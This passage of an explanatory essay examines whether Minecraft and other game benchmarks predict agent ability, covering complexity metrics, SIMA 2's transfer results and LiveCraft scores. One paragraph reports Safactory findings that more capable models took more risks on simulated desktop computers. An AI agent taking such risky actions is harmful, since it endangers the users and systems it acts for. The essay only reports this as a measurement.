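They call this an upper limit for POGO, arguing that the share of successes can only fall as the agent gets more actions. In fact, the share rises. If the limit rises to 14, each of the 792 sequences still succeeds whatever the agent does with its last action, and an agent that wastes one action can now also reach the tree.

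The calculation also leaves out Polycraft's teleport command. If the agent could teleport to any of the arena's 1,292 positions, it would have 1,335 actions to choose from but would need only two correct choices, to land beside the tree and then hit it. A random agent would then succeed on average at least once in about 1.8 million attempts, roughly a trillion times more often than calculated.

For diversity, they count the facts needed to describe the arena at one moment. A tree takes three (its name and two coordinates), a chest takes 81 because it has 39 slots, and a character takes 86. They then compute the normalized entropy from each element's share *p* of the total:

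$$H = \frac{-\sum p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 N}$$

With *N* = 11 elements, the result is 0.87. The two traders make up about 25% of the description and the five trees 2%, although the task is impossible without trees. The text lists the crafting table among the objects that take three facts, but the calculation uses 81 facts for it. Using three instead lowers the result to 0.82.

It is also unclear whether 0.87 is high or low. The paper states that diversity is greatest when normalized entropy is near 0.5, and it interprets a value of 0.925 for a set of photographs as low diversity. But for Monopoly, it treats an entropy near 1.0 as a sign of high complexity.

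None of this shows that the measures predict difficulty. Doctor and colleagues leave open whether tasks in a more complex world are always harder, or harder only on average. One of their examples suggests that size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. An arena with a million trees and a thousand useful objects has an astronomical number of possible states, but an agent that has to cut down one tree can walk to the nearest.

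Their cart and pole experiment is more direct evidence against the measures. When they raised gravity from 9.8 to 250 metres per second squared, the average performance of a deep Q-network fell by about half. Yet the share of successful action sequences hardly changed (0.117 and 0.112), and the diversity values were also similar. The measures do detect some differences between worlds, since three-dimensional pole balancing measured as sparser and more diverse, but they barely changed with gravity.

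### From other games into Minecraft

Studies of transfer train an agent in some worlds and test it in others, so they do not need a common scale. In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team trained an agent in three research environments and seven commercial games, including Valheim, No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3 but not Minecraft. The team started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model, and trained it mostly on recordings of people playing, then by reinforcement learning. The agent, also called SIMA 2, receives video of the screen and responds with key presses and mouse movements.

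The Minecraft test consisted of 50 MineDojo tasks in combat, harvesting and the technology chain, each with 15 starting situations. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of the 50 categories. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, did so in only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider.

The number of completed categories is a weak measure of reliability. If one success in 15 attempts is enough to complete a category, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 54% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵) of completing any given category, and would complete about 27 of the 50 on average. SIMA 2's average success rate was higher than 5%, since it was more than ten percentage points above SIMA 1's.

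For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft. These players succeeded in about 19% of first attempts on 16 of the tasks. The team counted only first attempts because people learned how the game worked within two or three tasks. The team warns against reading too much into the comparison. People more often ran out of time, while the agents failed because they explored badly.

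Minecraft is also more familiar to SIMA 2 than the design suggests, because Gemini's training data contain a great deal about the game. The team chose Minecraft partly to see whether the agent could use that knowledge. SIMA 1 learned language only from descriptions of gameplay, so the gap between the two agents reflects knowledge as well as skill at the controls.

Knowledge alone was not enough to play. Without the game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of tasks in the ten training worlds and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%, even after extensive prompt work. The trained agent also transferred some skill to ASKA, a Viking survival game that became available only in June 2024. Together these results are good evidence that an agent can learn to move, fight and use menus in some games and apply those skills in another. They provide little evidence about whether long-range planning transfers,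 because most of the tasks are short and the team lists long tasks and the agent's brief memory among its remaining weaknesses.

The team also placed SIMA 2 in photorealistic scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that creates interactive worlds from a description or picture. After practising in city scenes, the agent scored higher on most tasks in natural scenes where it had not practised. This extends the transfer beyond game graphics, though a Gemini model scored the tasks and Genie 3 generated all the scenes.

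### From games to other tasks

Transfer out of games is harder to find. The SIMA Team measured how the game training affected Gemini's results on three tests that have nothing to do with games. The changes are relative to the original model's score:

| Test | After training on recordings | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
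| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The team calls the losses modest. A model that had answered 60% of the science questions correctly would get about 48% right after the full training. The losses occurred even though the team mixed ordinary training data with the gameplay to protect these abilities.

*Play to Generalize* (2025), by contrast, reports that a model improved at mathematics problems with pictures after practising Snake and a game about rotating objects, although this stage of training contained no mathematics. It did better than models that had practised on mathematics problems. One possible reason for the difference is that SIMA 2 learned to produce key presses, which don't help in an exam, while Snake and rotation puzzles exercise reasoning about positions and shapes, which geometry questions also require.

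To show that the games themselves matter, researchers have to compare practice on games with the same kind of practice on something else. *GlyphBench* (2026) compares a model that practised on games with one that practised on mathematics and another that practised on code, using reasoning tests from outside all the games. It also cites an earlier study, lmgame-Bench, in which practice on a single game improved results on unfamiliar games and on planning tasks outside games.

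None of these experiments trains a model in Minecraft and then measures its performance on other tasks. Even if one did and found an improvement, that would not show that Minecraft scores predict ability elsewhere. Training in Minecraft could improve a model's planning even if the scores of models never trained there did not predict how well they plan in other settings.

### Coding scores and Minecraft scores

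Claude Opus 5.5 shows the sharpest contrast between Minecraft and other tests. Xie and colleagues report that it solves 64.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents type commands into a computer. In *LiveCraft*, it solved none of the 29 default tasks when it played from the screen in real time.

The contrast shows that a model can be good at long software tasks without being able to finish Minecraft tasks through a player's controls, but the two abilities may still be related. Opus 5.5 ran at maximum reasoning effort in one test and medium effort in the other. More importantly, the gap between one model's two percentages mostly reflects how hard each set of tasks is. Opus 5.5 had the highest average *LiveCraft* score of the four systems tested at the screen (17.0, against 7.3 to 12.2 for the others). If it also led them on Terminal-Bench, both tests would rank it first of the four.

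The contrast also shrinks when Minecraft works more like a terminal. A terminal's files usually don't change while the model thinks, and its error messages arrive as text. Opus 5.5 had both advantages in Minecraft when it used basic tools and the clock was paused, and it solved eight of the 29 tasks.

The same reasoning applies to Faldor and colleagues' claim. Their Gemini run plainly involved skills that software work requires, but the more the interface resembles software work, the less a Minecraft score adds to what a coding test already shows. Any extra information would come from the length of the run, the teamwork and the need to recover from disasters. To test whether performance under these conditions carries over to software work, researchers would have to run several models in the same set-up and compare their scores with their results on long software projects.

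Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Safactory* shows that the contrast extends beyond Minecraft. Largely the same models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, completed most of their tasks in an environment built around software tools, but all did poorly in simulated households.

The relation between ability and safe behaviour also varied between environments. Models that completed more tasks were harder to manipulate on simulated phones, but tended to take more risks on desktop computers. A score from one environment would therefore be an unreliable guide even to whether a more capable model is safer in another.

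### What a block world leaves out

Robots face difficulties that are absent from Minecraft. Doctor and colleagues describe a planning system for underwater vehicles that its developers first tested in a simulator, where sensor readings changed only when the world did. In the sea, noise produced many different readings for effectively the same situation. The system kept finding discrepancies between its model and its sensors and replanning, which can leave a robot frozen, adrift or out of contact. The developers solved the problem by grouping the readings into broader ranges before passing them to the planner.

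An agent in Minecraft or Polycraft may lack some facts, but the data it receives are exact. Muhammad and colleagues' agent treats every mismatch with its predictions as a possible novelty. This works well with exact data but would cause trouble at sea, where sensor errors would also produce mismatches.

Movement is also simpler in POGO, where the character moves by whole blocks and the game waits for its next command, so a planner can treat the arena much like a board game. A pole on a cart moves continuously, so Doctor and colleagues had to divide its position and speed into steps to apply their measures. They note that using only "left, middle, right" may make the pole impossible to control. The SIMA Team makes the related point about robots that AI systems learned to play chess and summarize legal texts before they could clear a dinner table. Clearing a table also involves feeling how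 firmly one is holding a glass, but SIMA 2 receives only images and text.

Mistakes do little lasting harm in a game, where the Gemini agents could die 605 times and still succeed. A real vehicle that sinks on its first attempt doesn't reappear at its starting point for another try. An agent that has learned in Minecraft to try things and recover may therefore have learned the wrong habit for a robot, though a useful one for writing software, where it can usually undo a mistake.

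The SIMA Team hopes its agents' skills will eventually transfer to robots, but its results all come from virtual worlds. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, was open-minded about such transfer but said that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games", according to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.
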